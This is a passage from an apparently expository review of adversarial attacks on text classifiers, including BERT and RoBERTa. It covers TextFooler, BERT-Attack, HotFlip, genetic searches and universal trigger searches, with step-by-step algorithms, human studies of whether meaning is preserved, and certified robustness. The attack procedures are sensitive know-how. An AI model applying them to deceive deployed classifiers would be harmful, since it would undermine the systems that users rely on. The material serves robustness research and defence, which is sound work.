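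But people read words, and a shifted embedding usually doesn't match any word. To get readable sentences, Gao and Oates looked up the nearest token to each shifted embedding and replaced one token per sentence. The effect again depended on the sentence. Replacing "and" with a comma in "i walk and dana runs" preserves the meaning, but the replacement that produced "a bears sniffed" made the sentence ungrammatical. The paper reports accuracy only for the shifted embeddings and gives only examples of the readable sentences. The experiment therefore shows that a text classifier can be vulnerable to the same shift in embeddings across many inputs, as image networks are to the same change in pixels, but not that an attacker can exploit this weakness by replacing words without changing the correct label.

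Extra requirements can also make universal attacks less successful outside text. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) tested universal perturbations against systems that recognise people's activities from changes in Wi-Fi signals. Requiring the perturbations to be realistic cut the average success rate from 59.1% to 30.3% on one data set and from 72.3% to 20.5% on another, though the rates varied widely between models.

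### Certified robustness

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, since a better attack might succeed. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a given bound can make the model wrong on a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model is guaranteed to get right.

Most certificates cover single-input attacks. These guarantees also hold against universal attacks, because a universal attacker with the same bound can't do more damage, but they are too pessimistic. Suppose that one image is vulnerable only to patterns that lighten its left half, and another only to patterns that darken it. Since each image can be attacked separately, a single-input certificate can't guarantee that the model classifies either one correctly. But no single pattern can both lighten and darken the left half, so under a universal attack the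 model always gets at least one image right. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, point out that checking each input separately can never prove this.

*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first certificate designed for trained models under universal attack. For each image and each wrong label, the method computes a linear function of the perturbation that never exceeds the margin by which the correct label's score beats the wrong label's. An optimiser then looks for the one shared perturbation that leaves the most images where these functions no longer guarantee the right answer. The remaining images give a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

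The table compares the two kinds of certificate on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The bound is the largest permitted change to a pixel on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Study | Images and network | Bound | Certified accuracy, single-input attacks | Certified accuracy, universal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Digits, four-layer network | 8/255 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Digits, same design trained on attacked images | 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
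| Zeng and colleagues | Photographs, small residual network | 1/255 | 43.3% | 46.3% |
| Banerjee and Singh | Digits, small convolutional network | 0.08 | 38.5% | 54.0% |
| Banerjee and Singh | Photographs, medium network trained for certification | 3/255 | 46.0% | 71.0% |

The gaps range from 3 to 25 percentage points, but they do not measure exactly how much harder it is to find one change that works for all inputs. Every figure is a guaranteed minimum, so true accuracy may be higher in either column. Banerjee and Singh also used tighter bounds than the single-input method they compared against. On their two networks in the table, the method of Zeng and colleagues certified only 48% and 50%, so part of the larger gap may come from better bounds. Still, looser bounds are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh,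 2024) reports that even methods that settle every single-input question exactly are imprecise for universal perturbations, because they ignore that the inputs all share one perturbation.

The result also depends on the size of the group. Banerjee and Singh certified 20 digits or 10 photographs at a time, which in effect lets the attacker choose a new perturbation for each group. Xu and Singh prove that the average of such results is never higher than the accuracy under one perturbation for the whole data set. With groups of one, the result is the single-input certificate. Zeng and colleagues add a statistical correction to reach conclusions about images outside the sample. In one test with 1,000 digits, they could state with at least 90% confidence that the accuracy under any universal perturbation within the bound was above 84.73%.

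Defending only against universal attacks also sacrifices less accuracy on unaltered inputs than defending against single-input attacks. Xu and Singh trained a network on images altered with perturbations computed for other images in the same batch. It classified 63.12% of unaltered photographs correctly, against 52.82% for the best earlier method of certified training, which defends against single-input attacks. The two had similar certified accuracy against universal attacks, at 39.88% and 40.90%. When Xu and Singh also included each image's own perturbation in training, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 50.24%, while certified accuracy hardly changed. They warn that a network trained only against universal attacks could give its users a false sense of security if attackers can tailor a perturbation to each input.

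In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still call the verification of properties that involve several inputs "much underexplored". The certificates described here also depend on a numerical bound that has the same meaning for every input. A certificate for label-preserving changes to text would have to specify which words are harmless in which sentences.

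### Where the inequality doesn't apply

The inequality applies only when both attackers can make the same changes. Single-input attacks on text often swap synonyms while universal ones add a phrase, so we can't use the inequality to predict which will do better.

The comparison also uses a fixed set of inputs, whereas a universal attacker usually finds a change on one sample and uses it on new texts. This can only widen the gap, since a change chosen on old inputs can't beat the best change for the new ones. The loss was small for images in the experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, where success rates were at most about two points lower on new images than on those used for the search. Gao and Oates found that a shift computed from a tenth of the training data was about as harmful as shifts computed from larger shares.

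An imperfect search can reverse the ranking. Gao and Oates compared their shared shift with a separate shift for each token in the vocabulary. Separate shifts give the attacker more freedom, because the shared shift is just the case where they are all identical. But on a task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the separate shifts left the classifier's accuracy at 90.8%, while the shared shift reduced it to 49.9%. This is probably because many tokens are rare, so the search had few examples from which to learn their shifts.

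A search on a single text can also get stuck at a poor solution that no small edit improves. A search over many texts may get past that point because an edit that doesn't help on one text helps on others. This may be why universal searches against large language models sometimes match single-input ones. The single-input attacker has then missed an available change. A tester can prevent this by adding the best universal change to the candidates for every input, so the measured single-input rate is at least as high as the universal one.

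## How single-input attacks search, and whether they keep the meaning

A single-input attack must choose which words to change and what to replace them with. Trying every combination is rarely practical. A 20-word sentence with 50 possible replacements for each word has 1,000 variants with one word changed, 475,000 with two and more than 140 million with three. The best-known attacks date from 2017 to 2020 and differ mainly in how they narrow this search. Their designers usually reported that the altered texts kept their meaning, but later studies with human readers have mostly found that they kept it less well than reported.

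### Scoring replacements with the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that reads text one character at a time. They had white-box access, so they could use the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible character swap at once. Michel and colleagues applied the same idea to whole words in translation systems. Let wᵢ be the embedding of the word at position i, ŵ the embedding of a possible replacement, and L a loss that rises as the model gets worse. The estimated rise in L is

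score(i, ŵ) = (ŵ − wᵢ) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to wᵢ. The attacker computes this score for every position and every word in the vocabulary and makes the swap with the highest score. For translation, Michel and colleagues used

L = Σₜ log(1 − p(yₜ | x̂, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where x̂ is the altered sentence, yₜ is word t of the correct translation and p is the model's probability for that word, given the correct words before it. L rises as the correct words become less likely.

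In an invented example, each embedding has only two numbers, "superb" in a film review is at (1.0, 0.5), and the gradient there is (2, −1).

| Replacement | Embedding | Difference from "superb" | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first-rate | (1.2, 0.4) | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.2 × 2 + (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.5 | 0.22 |
| splendid | (0.9, 0.8) | (−0.1, 0.3) | −0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.5 | 0.32 |
| awful | (3.0, −1.0) | (2.0, −1.5) | 2.0 × 2 + (−1.5) × (−1) = 5.5 | 2.50 |

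An attacker with no other limits picks "awful", which makes the review less favourable, so the model's new answer may be correct. The score for "awful" is also the least reliable of the three, because the gradient approximates the loss well only near the original word, and "awful" is the farthest from it.

Ebrahimi and colleagues' method is fast because one run of the model and one gradient computation give the scores for all swaps. To make several changes, they used a beam search, which keeps the ten best partly altered texts at each step and recomputes the gradient for each. On a classifier that sorts news into four topics, the search caused wrong answers with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the texts. When the threshold was 50% confidence instead, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label for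 a story about the centenary of Soweto from world news to science and technology.

These misspellings hardly affected human readers. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a change only if it produced a string outside the vocabulary, so that one real word could not turn into another. They asked people to classify 600 news texts, half of them altered. Median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered texts.

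Whole words were much harder to replace without changing the meaning. For a sentiment classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the old and new words to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they did not replace function words such as "the". With at most two replacements, they found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. One replaced "good" with "terrific" in a review that was clearly negative overall.

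### Two limits on the replacement word

Michel and colleagues limited the choice of replacement word in two ways to protect the meaning. One of these, the nearest-neighbour limit, would rule out "awful" in the invented example and leave "first-rate" as the best choice. But in the French question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the nearest-neighbour attack replaced "Pourquoi" with "interrogez" ("interrogate").

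The other limit allows only misspellings. The attack swaps neighbouring letters inside a word, leaving the first and last letters in place, until the result is no longer in the model's vocabulary. If the word is too short or no swap works, it repeats the last letter. For example, it changed "Pourquoi" to "Puorquoi", which a French reader will recognise.

Character swaps were the most successful of the three attacks that Michel and colleagues compared. They work well against a system with a fixed list of words because it treats all unknown words the same, while a reader can still tell what each one should be. They did less damage to systems that split words into pieces. For one French-to-English network, the loss of translation quality was 19.8% when words were split, compared with 23.6% when they were not.

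### TextFooler

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, doesn't need the gradient. It needs only black-box access with confidence scores. Given a text X with correct label Y, it works as follows:

1. Delete each word w in turn and compute its importance, I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w), where F is the model's confidence in Y. If the deletion changes the model's answer, add the rise in its confidence in the new answer.
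2. Sort the words by importance and remove function words from the list.
3. Take the most important word left and find up to 50 synonyms, using embeddings designed to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
4. Discard candidates with a different part of speech, and those that lower the sentence's similarity score from the sentence encoder USE too far.
5. If any remaining candidate changes the model's answer, use the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise, use the one that most reduces the model's confidence in Y, and return to step 3 for the next word.

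If the model is 95% confident that a review is positive, and 60% confident without "superb", the importance of "superb" is 0.35. The attacker needs one query for each word to compute these scores and then one for each candidate that passes the filters.

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words, using an average of 166 queries per review. On reviews averaging 215 words, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with 6.1% of the words changed and an average of 1,134 queries. The word ranking in the first step was essential, because when Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%. Removing the sentence-similarity filter had a much smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%.

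Jin and colleagues also describe errors the attack makes. It can choose a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, as when "shows the ransom money" became "testify the ransom money". It can also make a replacement that changes the correct answer in one task but not in another. Replacing "kid" with "girl" would seldom matter in a film review, but it matters in NLI because the premise that a kid with a red hat is running entails "a kid is running" but leaves open whether "a girl is running".

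### Substitutes from a masked language model

A list of synonyms offers the same replacements for a word whatever sentence it appears in, so *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to suggest replacements instead. BERT is a masked language model, trained to predict hidden words from their context. The attack ranks words by importance much as TextFooler does, but hides each word instead of deleting it. Then, starting with the most important word, it tries BERT's most likely predictions at each position until the target model's answer changes.

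Li and colleagues use BERT to generate replacement words, and they leave the original word visible in the input. If they hid "cat" in "I like the cat", nothing in the sentence would favor "cat" over "dog". Even with the word visible, BERT may produce antonyms. Li and colleagues filter these out with a dictionary, but only for sentiment tasks.

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) also takes suggestions from BERT, and can insert new words as well as replace old ones. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, report that BAE requires a USE similarity score of at least 0.936, while BERT-Attack accepts anything above 0.2. In their tests on customer reviews, BERT-Attack succeeded 93.5% of the time and BAE 31.5%. But BAE's stricter threshold did not make its replacements better, as the human ratings below show.

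### Genetic search

TextFooler and BERT-Attack are greedy, because they choose a replacement for one word before moving to the next and never revisit that choice. A genetic search keeps many altered versions of the text at once. It scores each version by how close it comes to fooling the model, combines parts of the best ones into new versions, adds more random replacements, and repeats. It can therefore find replacements that fool the model together even if none has much effect alone.

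The standard example for text is the attack that Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). As configured in *TextAttack* (2020), a software library that most later studies use, the attack keeps 60 versions of the input for up to 20 rounds. It considers up to eight synonyms for a word, changes at most 20% of the words, and uses a language model to remove replacements that fit the context badly.

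Li and colleagues compared the three methods on customer reviews that BERT had classified with 95.6% accuracy.

| Attack | Accuracy after the attack | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| Genetic attack | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |

TextFooler looked stronger than genetic search in earlier comparisons because it had looser rules about which replacements it could use. Morris and colleagues gave TextFooler's greedy search and the genetic search identical rules and ran both on the same film reviews. With TextFooler's own rules, the greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of the reviews and the genetic search on 95.0%. With much stricter rules, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%. The genetic search succeeded slightly more often under both sets of rules, but it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

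Genetic search can also work when the attacker sees only the model's answer, with no confidence score. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that first replaces words with random synonyms, at up to 30% of the positions, until the answer changes. It then restores the original words one at a time, using similarity to the original text to decide the order, for as long as the answer stays wrong. The genetic search starts from the resulting text.

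### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers check TextFooler's output on 100 film reviews and 100 NLI examples. The judges marked each altered sentence as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (half a point) or dissimilar (0). The average score was 0.91 for the film reviews and 0.86 for NLI. The judges gave the original and altered texts the same label for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the NLI examples.

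Morris and colleagues instead measured how well the changes preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below the 4 they require. One successful TextFooler attack changed the description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

They then built a stricter version of TextFooler that required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and 0.98 between the old and new sentences. It also rejected any change that made a grammar checker report a new error. The ratings rose to about 4, but the attack now rarely succeeded.

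| Data | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, strict rules | Success, original rules | Success, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Customer reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| NLI, image captions | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| NLI, mixed sources | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

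The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in success rates. Removing it raised them back to between 52.9% and 87.1%, while removing the grammar checker raised them by less than two points. However, Hauser and colleagues point out that strict thresholds also reject some replacements that people would accept, so the rates in the last column probably underestimate how often a meaning-preserving attack exists.

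The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 people about the labels and meaning of more than 3,000 original and altered reviews. The altered reviews came from nine attacks on a small relative of BERT. Participants gave 71.86% of the altered reviews the original label, compared with 88.78% of the unaltered ones. This gap of about 17 points is a better measure of the damage than the 28% of altered reviews that participants labelled differently, because participants also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the unaltered reviews.

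| Attack | Given the original label | Meaning kept (1 to 4) | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |

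With two possible labels, 55.4% is little better than guessing. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack, which take their suggestions from masked language models, did worse at preserving labels than most of the other attacks. Yet BAE's texts aroused less suspicion than those of every other attack except FGA, a faster version of the genetic attack, so how natural a text seems is a poor guide to whether it keeps its meaning. For the bottom four attacks in the table, the share of original labels did not differ significantly from the share for unaltered reviews.

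Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the number of changed words had no effect on whether people still gave a text its original label. Limiting the number of changes, as many attacks do, may therefore do little to preserve the label. But the study covered only sentiment and texts of up to 50 words. It also sampled heavily and lightly altered texts in equal numbers, which may not match what the attacks usually produce.

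Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, compared four of these attacks with people. They asked 43 crowdworkers to replace words in film reviews to fool RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, while preserving the meaning and grammar. The workers could see which words mattered most to the model and how each change affected its answer. They fooled it on 48.8% of 170 reviews, but other people found that only 58% of those successes kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler, 86% for the genetic attack, and 82% for both BAE and a search based on units of meaning.

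However, people needed far fewer queries, averaging 10.9 among successful attacks that kept the sentiment, compared with 515 for TextFooler and 3,558 for the genetic attack. Their difficulty in keeping the sentiment suggests that allowing only single-word replacements is a serious restriction, and Mozes and colleagues propose that attacks work on whole phrases instead.

Hauser and colleagues reached the most negative conclusion. They showed crowdworkers single replacements with a few words of context and asked whether each preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements averaged above 5 ("somewhat agree"), and BAE's share was 3%. Since most attacks replace several words, they then estimated the share of successful attacks in which every replacement is acceptable,

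P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of attacks that replace i words and q is the share of acceptable replacements. If q is 0.24, an attack with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two has about 6%, and one with three has just over 1%. Hauser and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's successes were valid and about 1% of BAE's.

### Why the studies disagree

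For TextFooler, the results are more consistent than they first appear. The main difference is in what the researchers asked.

| Study | What people judged | TextFooler | Genetic attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Label of the film review | 92% | – | – |
| Mozes and colleagues | Sentiment of the film review | 93% | 86% | 82% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Sentiment of the review | 85.9% | 84.2% | 55.4% |
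| Jin and colleagues | Similarity, 0 to 1 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Morris and colleagues | Meaning preserved, 1 to 5 | 3.28 | 2.70 | – |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Meaning preserved, 1 to 4 | 2.47 | 2.67 | 1.70 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Single replacements rated above 5 out of 7 | 24% | – | 3% |

In all three studies where people labeled the text, TextFooler preserved the label in 86% to 93% of cases. When researchers asked people directly whether the meaning was preserved, the ratings were near the middle of the scale. An example from the study by Mozes and colleagues shows how both results can be true. TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which reverses the phrase's meaning, but people still gave the full review the most negative rating because the rest of it was negative.

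This difference greatly affects estimates of valid success. Mozes and colleagues found that TextFooler fooled RoBERTa on 99.4% of the reviews and that 93% of its successes kept the sentiment, which suggests a valid success rate of about 92%. On reviews from the same collection, the strict version by Morris and colleagues succeeded against BERT only 13.9% of the time. The 92% figure is more relevant to testing whether a sentiment classifier makes mistakes, and the 13.9% figure to cases where the text must convey the same message.

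The wording of the question also matters. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same context, so the researchers had to add a note explaining the task. They also argue that people comparing two long texts with only a few differences may not check the details, which would explain high similarity scores like those of Jin and colleagues.

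For BAE, the two label studies still disagree, with 82% in one and 55.4% in the other. Text length is a likely reason. Dyrmishi and colleagues used reviews of up to 50 words, while Mozes and colleagues' collection contains much longer ones, in which one bad replacement leaves more of the original evidence intact. Mozes and colleagues also excluded 80 texts whose average rating was exactly halfway between negative and positive. The attacks may have blurred the sentiment of those texts.

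Hauser and colleagues' formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. They consider this generous to the attacks, since readers are probably less tolerant of several changes together, but the formula can underestimate the share of valid attacks if good replacements cluster in the same texts. For example, if every text has two replacements, and both are acceptable in half of the texts and neither in the other half, the formula gives 25% valid attacks when the true share is 50%. The low ratings for single replacements are therefore firmer evidence than the estimate that 96% to 99% of attacks are invalid.

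Part of TextFooler's success also came from its similarity check, which Hauser and colleagues noticed compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original. Each step can pass the check while the text drifts further from the original. When they kept the threshold but always compared with the original, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news and from 90.5% to 49.2% on customer reviews.

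This evidence is weak for tasks in which a single word can decide the answer. The large studies used sentiment or looked at single replacements in reviews and news. The 85% label agreement that Jin and colleagues found for NLI comes from only 100 examples. NLI sentences and fact-checking claims are short, so they have little other content to keep the answer the same when a word changes.

### Training on altered texts

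In adversarial training, developers add altered texts to a model's training data, with the original answers, to make the model more robust. This depends on the texts keeping their original meaning, because if the correct answer has changed, the developers are teaching the model a mistake.

Michel and colleagues tested this with translation. They trained systems on a weighted mix of two losses,

(1 − α) × loss on the original sentence + α × loss on the altered sentence,

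using the original translation as the target for both. With α = 1, the system sees only altered sentences. The table gives results for French to English. Quality is the chrF score on unaltered sentences, and the last column is the relative loss of quality under a character-swap attack.

| Altered sentences in training | α | Quality | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.67 | 23.60% |
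| Any replacement word | 1 | 53.39 | 25.67% |
| Character swaps | 1 | 55.60 | 15.72% |
| Any replacement word | 0.5 | 55.55 | 24.92% |
| Character swaps | 0.5 | 55.88 | 16.08% |

Training on unrestricted replacements made the system worse on ordinary sentences when α was 1, and it never helped against the attack. Training on character swaps reduced the attack's damage by about a third and made the system almost no worse on ordinary sentences. Michel and colleagues tested robustness only with character swaps, so it isn't surprising that training on them helped most. The effect on ordinary sentences is better evidence than the robustness results that it matters whether altered training examples keep their meaning.

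The benefits of retraining on adversarial examples are less clear for synonym attacks. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT with TextFooler's examples and found that its accuracy under a new attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with both TextFooler and its strict version. TextFooler produced 7,382 examples from 9,595 training reviews, and the strict version produced 825. Training on TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while training on the strict ones slightly raised it, but neither set made the model significantly more robust.

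Hauser and colleagues had more success without running an attack during training. They replaced up to 40% of the words in each training text, choosing important words and picking loose synonyms at random. This cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on news and from 90.5% to 29.8% on customer reviews. They then had the model classify eight randomly reworded copies of each input and combined the results, which brought both rates below 5%. An attacker who targets the combined system directly might do better, but they left that test to future work.

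### Newer searches

Researchers still use the attacks of 2019 and 2020 as tests. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2026) used TextFooler and BERT-Attack to evaluate a detector of adversarial texts. They note that the success rates of such attacks against current classifiers often exceed 90%. They also describe the attacks as preserving meaning, but the human studies only partly support this.

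Their detector hides important words one at a time and measures how far the embedding of the whole text moves. The embedding moved nearly twice as far for altered texts as for originals, and the best version of the detector classified between 75.5% and 96.8% of texts correctly, depending on the data, model and attack. The test used only altered texts that had fooled the model and did not require that people still give them the original label, so the detector may partly be picking up strange wording. Hauser and colleagues had found that TextFooler's replacement words were very rare in the training data. In the news collection, they occurred a median of 18 times, compared with 736 for the words they replaced.

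*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) combines a genetic algorithm with GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings, and picks the words to change at random so that the search doesn't get stuck. It reduces accuracy more than the earlier attacks it was compared with. But experiments by Morris and colleagues showed that lower accuracy can come from looser rules as well as from a better search. This is a particular concern with GloVe because, as Li and colleagues note, closeness in such embeddings doesn't guarantee a similar meaning.

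Attacks can also treat similarity as a goal instead of a fixed threshold. A multi-objective search scores each candidate separately for how well it fools the model and how similar it is to the original, and keeps every candidate that no other beats on both. Suppose candidate A scores 0.9 for fooling the model and 0.70 for similarity, B scores 0.6 and 0.95, and C scores 0.5 and 0.90. The search drops C, because B is better on both, and keeps A and B for the attacker to choose between. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (2020) combined a multi-objective search with a neural network that rewrites the candidates, so changes weren't limited to single-word replacements. Tuck and Verma describe a 2023 attack, ATGSL, that uses fine-tuned language models to balance success against the quality of the text.

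A search that maximises similarity can still produce second-order adversarial examples. It may do so more often than a search with a fixed threshold, because it favours texts that the similarity model scores too highly. Large language models could give such a search more candidates, since they can rewrite whole sentences.

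## How universal triggers are found, and why they often change the meaning

A universal trigger has to fool a model on many texts with the same few words, so the attacker searches for it on a sample of texts at once. Wallace and colleagues did this by adapting the gradient search that Ebrahimi and colleagues had used on single texts. The adapted search selects triggers only by their effect on the model's answers, without checking whether they change what a text says.

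### The search

The attacker first picks the wrong label that the model should give, such as "negative" for positive film reviews. If ỹ is this target label, f the model and L a loss that is low when f is confident in ỹ, the attacker wants the trigger t that minimises

average over x in the sample of L(ỹ, f(t + x)).

The search works as follows:

1. Choose the number of words. Longer triggers fool the model more often, but people notice them more easily.
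2. Start with "the" repeated, such as "the the the", and put it in front of every text in a batch.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each trigger word's embedding and average it over the batch.
4. Score every word in the vocabulary as a replacement at each position, using the same formula as for a single text but with the averaged gradient, and keep the best 20 or 40 candidates.
5. Run the model on the batch with these candidates in place, position by position from left to right, and keep the ones with the lowest loss.
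6. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops changing.
7. Test the trigger on texts that played no part in the search.

Step 5 can use a beam search, which carries several partial triggers forward instead of one. Wallace and colleagues found that beam search hardly improved attacks on classifiers, and they kept only the best trigger in the word-level ones. Beam search helped a lot against reading comprehension systems, where they kept five. Random starting points led to triggers with similar losses, so a model usually has several triggers that work.

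The averaging in step 3 is the main difference from a single-input search. The numbers in this invented example are the estimated change in loss when a candidate replaces "the". Lower numbers are better for the attacker.

| Candidate | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | −6 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Word B | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

An attacker targeting only the first review picks word A, while the universal attacker picks word B. The scoring formula is linear in the gradient, so averaging the gradients before scoring gives the same result as averaging the scores.

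Most single-input attacks replace words in the text, stop as soon as the model's answer changes, and can reject a replacement that doesn't suit the sentence. The trigger search adds new words without changing the original ones, and it has no similarity filter. It also needs the final test on unseen texts, because a trigger that works only on the sample isn't universal.

### Film reviews and the ban on sentiment words

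A search for a three-word trigger against a film-review classifier found "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these words in front of positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, so the trigger changed at least 66% of the previously correct answers. The trigger "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. A one-word trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%.

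Wallace and colleagues also attacked a classifier that builds its word embeddings from characters. Adding the four characters "u^{b" lowered its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. This string seems unlikely to turn praise into criticism, so most of the new errors are probably real mistakes by the classifier. Both classifiers were recurrent networks of a kind standard in 2019, so we can't tell from these scores how a current model would do.

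Wallace and colleagues excluded every word on a published list of sentiment words from the search. Without this exclusion, the search would have found more damaging words, but it might have returned something like "amazing" as a trigger for negative reviews. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, reran the algorithm on the same collection of reviews and mention no such exclusion. Their trigger for positive reviews was "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy from 91.0% to 8.6%. But putting these words before a favourable review adds an unfavourable opinion, and a reader could fairly call the result mixed or even negative. Some of the answers counted as errors may therefore be correct.

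The ban on sentiment words is a crude way to preserve meaning, because it applies to each word separately, regardless of the review, and misses words that aren't on the list. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, used the same list and still found the trigger "useless endurance useless", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, also filtered out sentiment words, but their triggers for customer reviews included "Horrible" and "inedible". In the training data, 4,136 of 4,158 occurrences of "Horrible" were in negative reviews.

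### The right label after "nobody"

Wallace and colleagues don't describe banning any words for NLI. A similar list for that task would have to include words like "not", "no" and "nobody".

They used SNLI, a large collection of premises and hypotheses based on photo captions, and put a single word in front of each hypothesis. They searched for these trigger words using the gradients of two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA), then tested whether the triggers transferred to a third model, a version of DA with ELMo embeddings. The table shows accuracy for some of the words.

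| Correct label of the original pair | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | none | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |

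Pairs in which the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis are usually called "neutral". With "nobody" added to the front of the hypothesis, DA labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions.

Whether these answers are wrong depends on what the new hypothesis means. In an example from *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (Verma and Agarwal, 2024), the premise is that a woman in a purple shirt is buying food from a street vendor. Adding the trigger "nobody" changes the hypothesis to "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside". A reader who treats "nobody" as a typo will still say entailment. A reader who takes it as a denial, roughly "nobody makes a purchase", will say contradiction, and then the model is right. A third reader may say that the hypothesis isn't a sentence and has no label.

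Wallace and colleagues don't report having people relabel the altered pairs, so we don't know how much of the fall from 89.49% to 0.03% is valid success.

The same doubt applies, less strongly, to other triggers on the list. Arockiaraj and colleagues found that "joyously" cut accuracy on entailment pairs to almost zero when the target was neutral. "Joyously a woman makes a purchase" is nearly good English, and since the premise doesn't mention her mood, neutral is the right answer. "Championship" is better evidence of a real weakness, because it is hard to read "championship a woman makes a purchase" as a new claim about the scene, yet DA labelled 98.40% of such pairs neutral. Even "spaghetti", which Arockiaraj and colleagues picked by hand, cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 19.6%.

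### Words that the training data ties to a label

The triggers work because certain words occur mostly under one label in the training data. The usual measure of this is pointwise mutual information (PMI),

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ],

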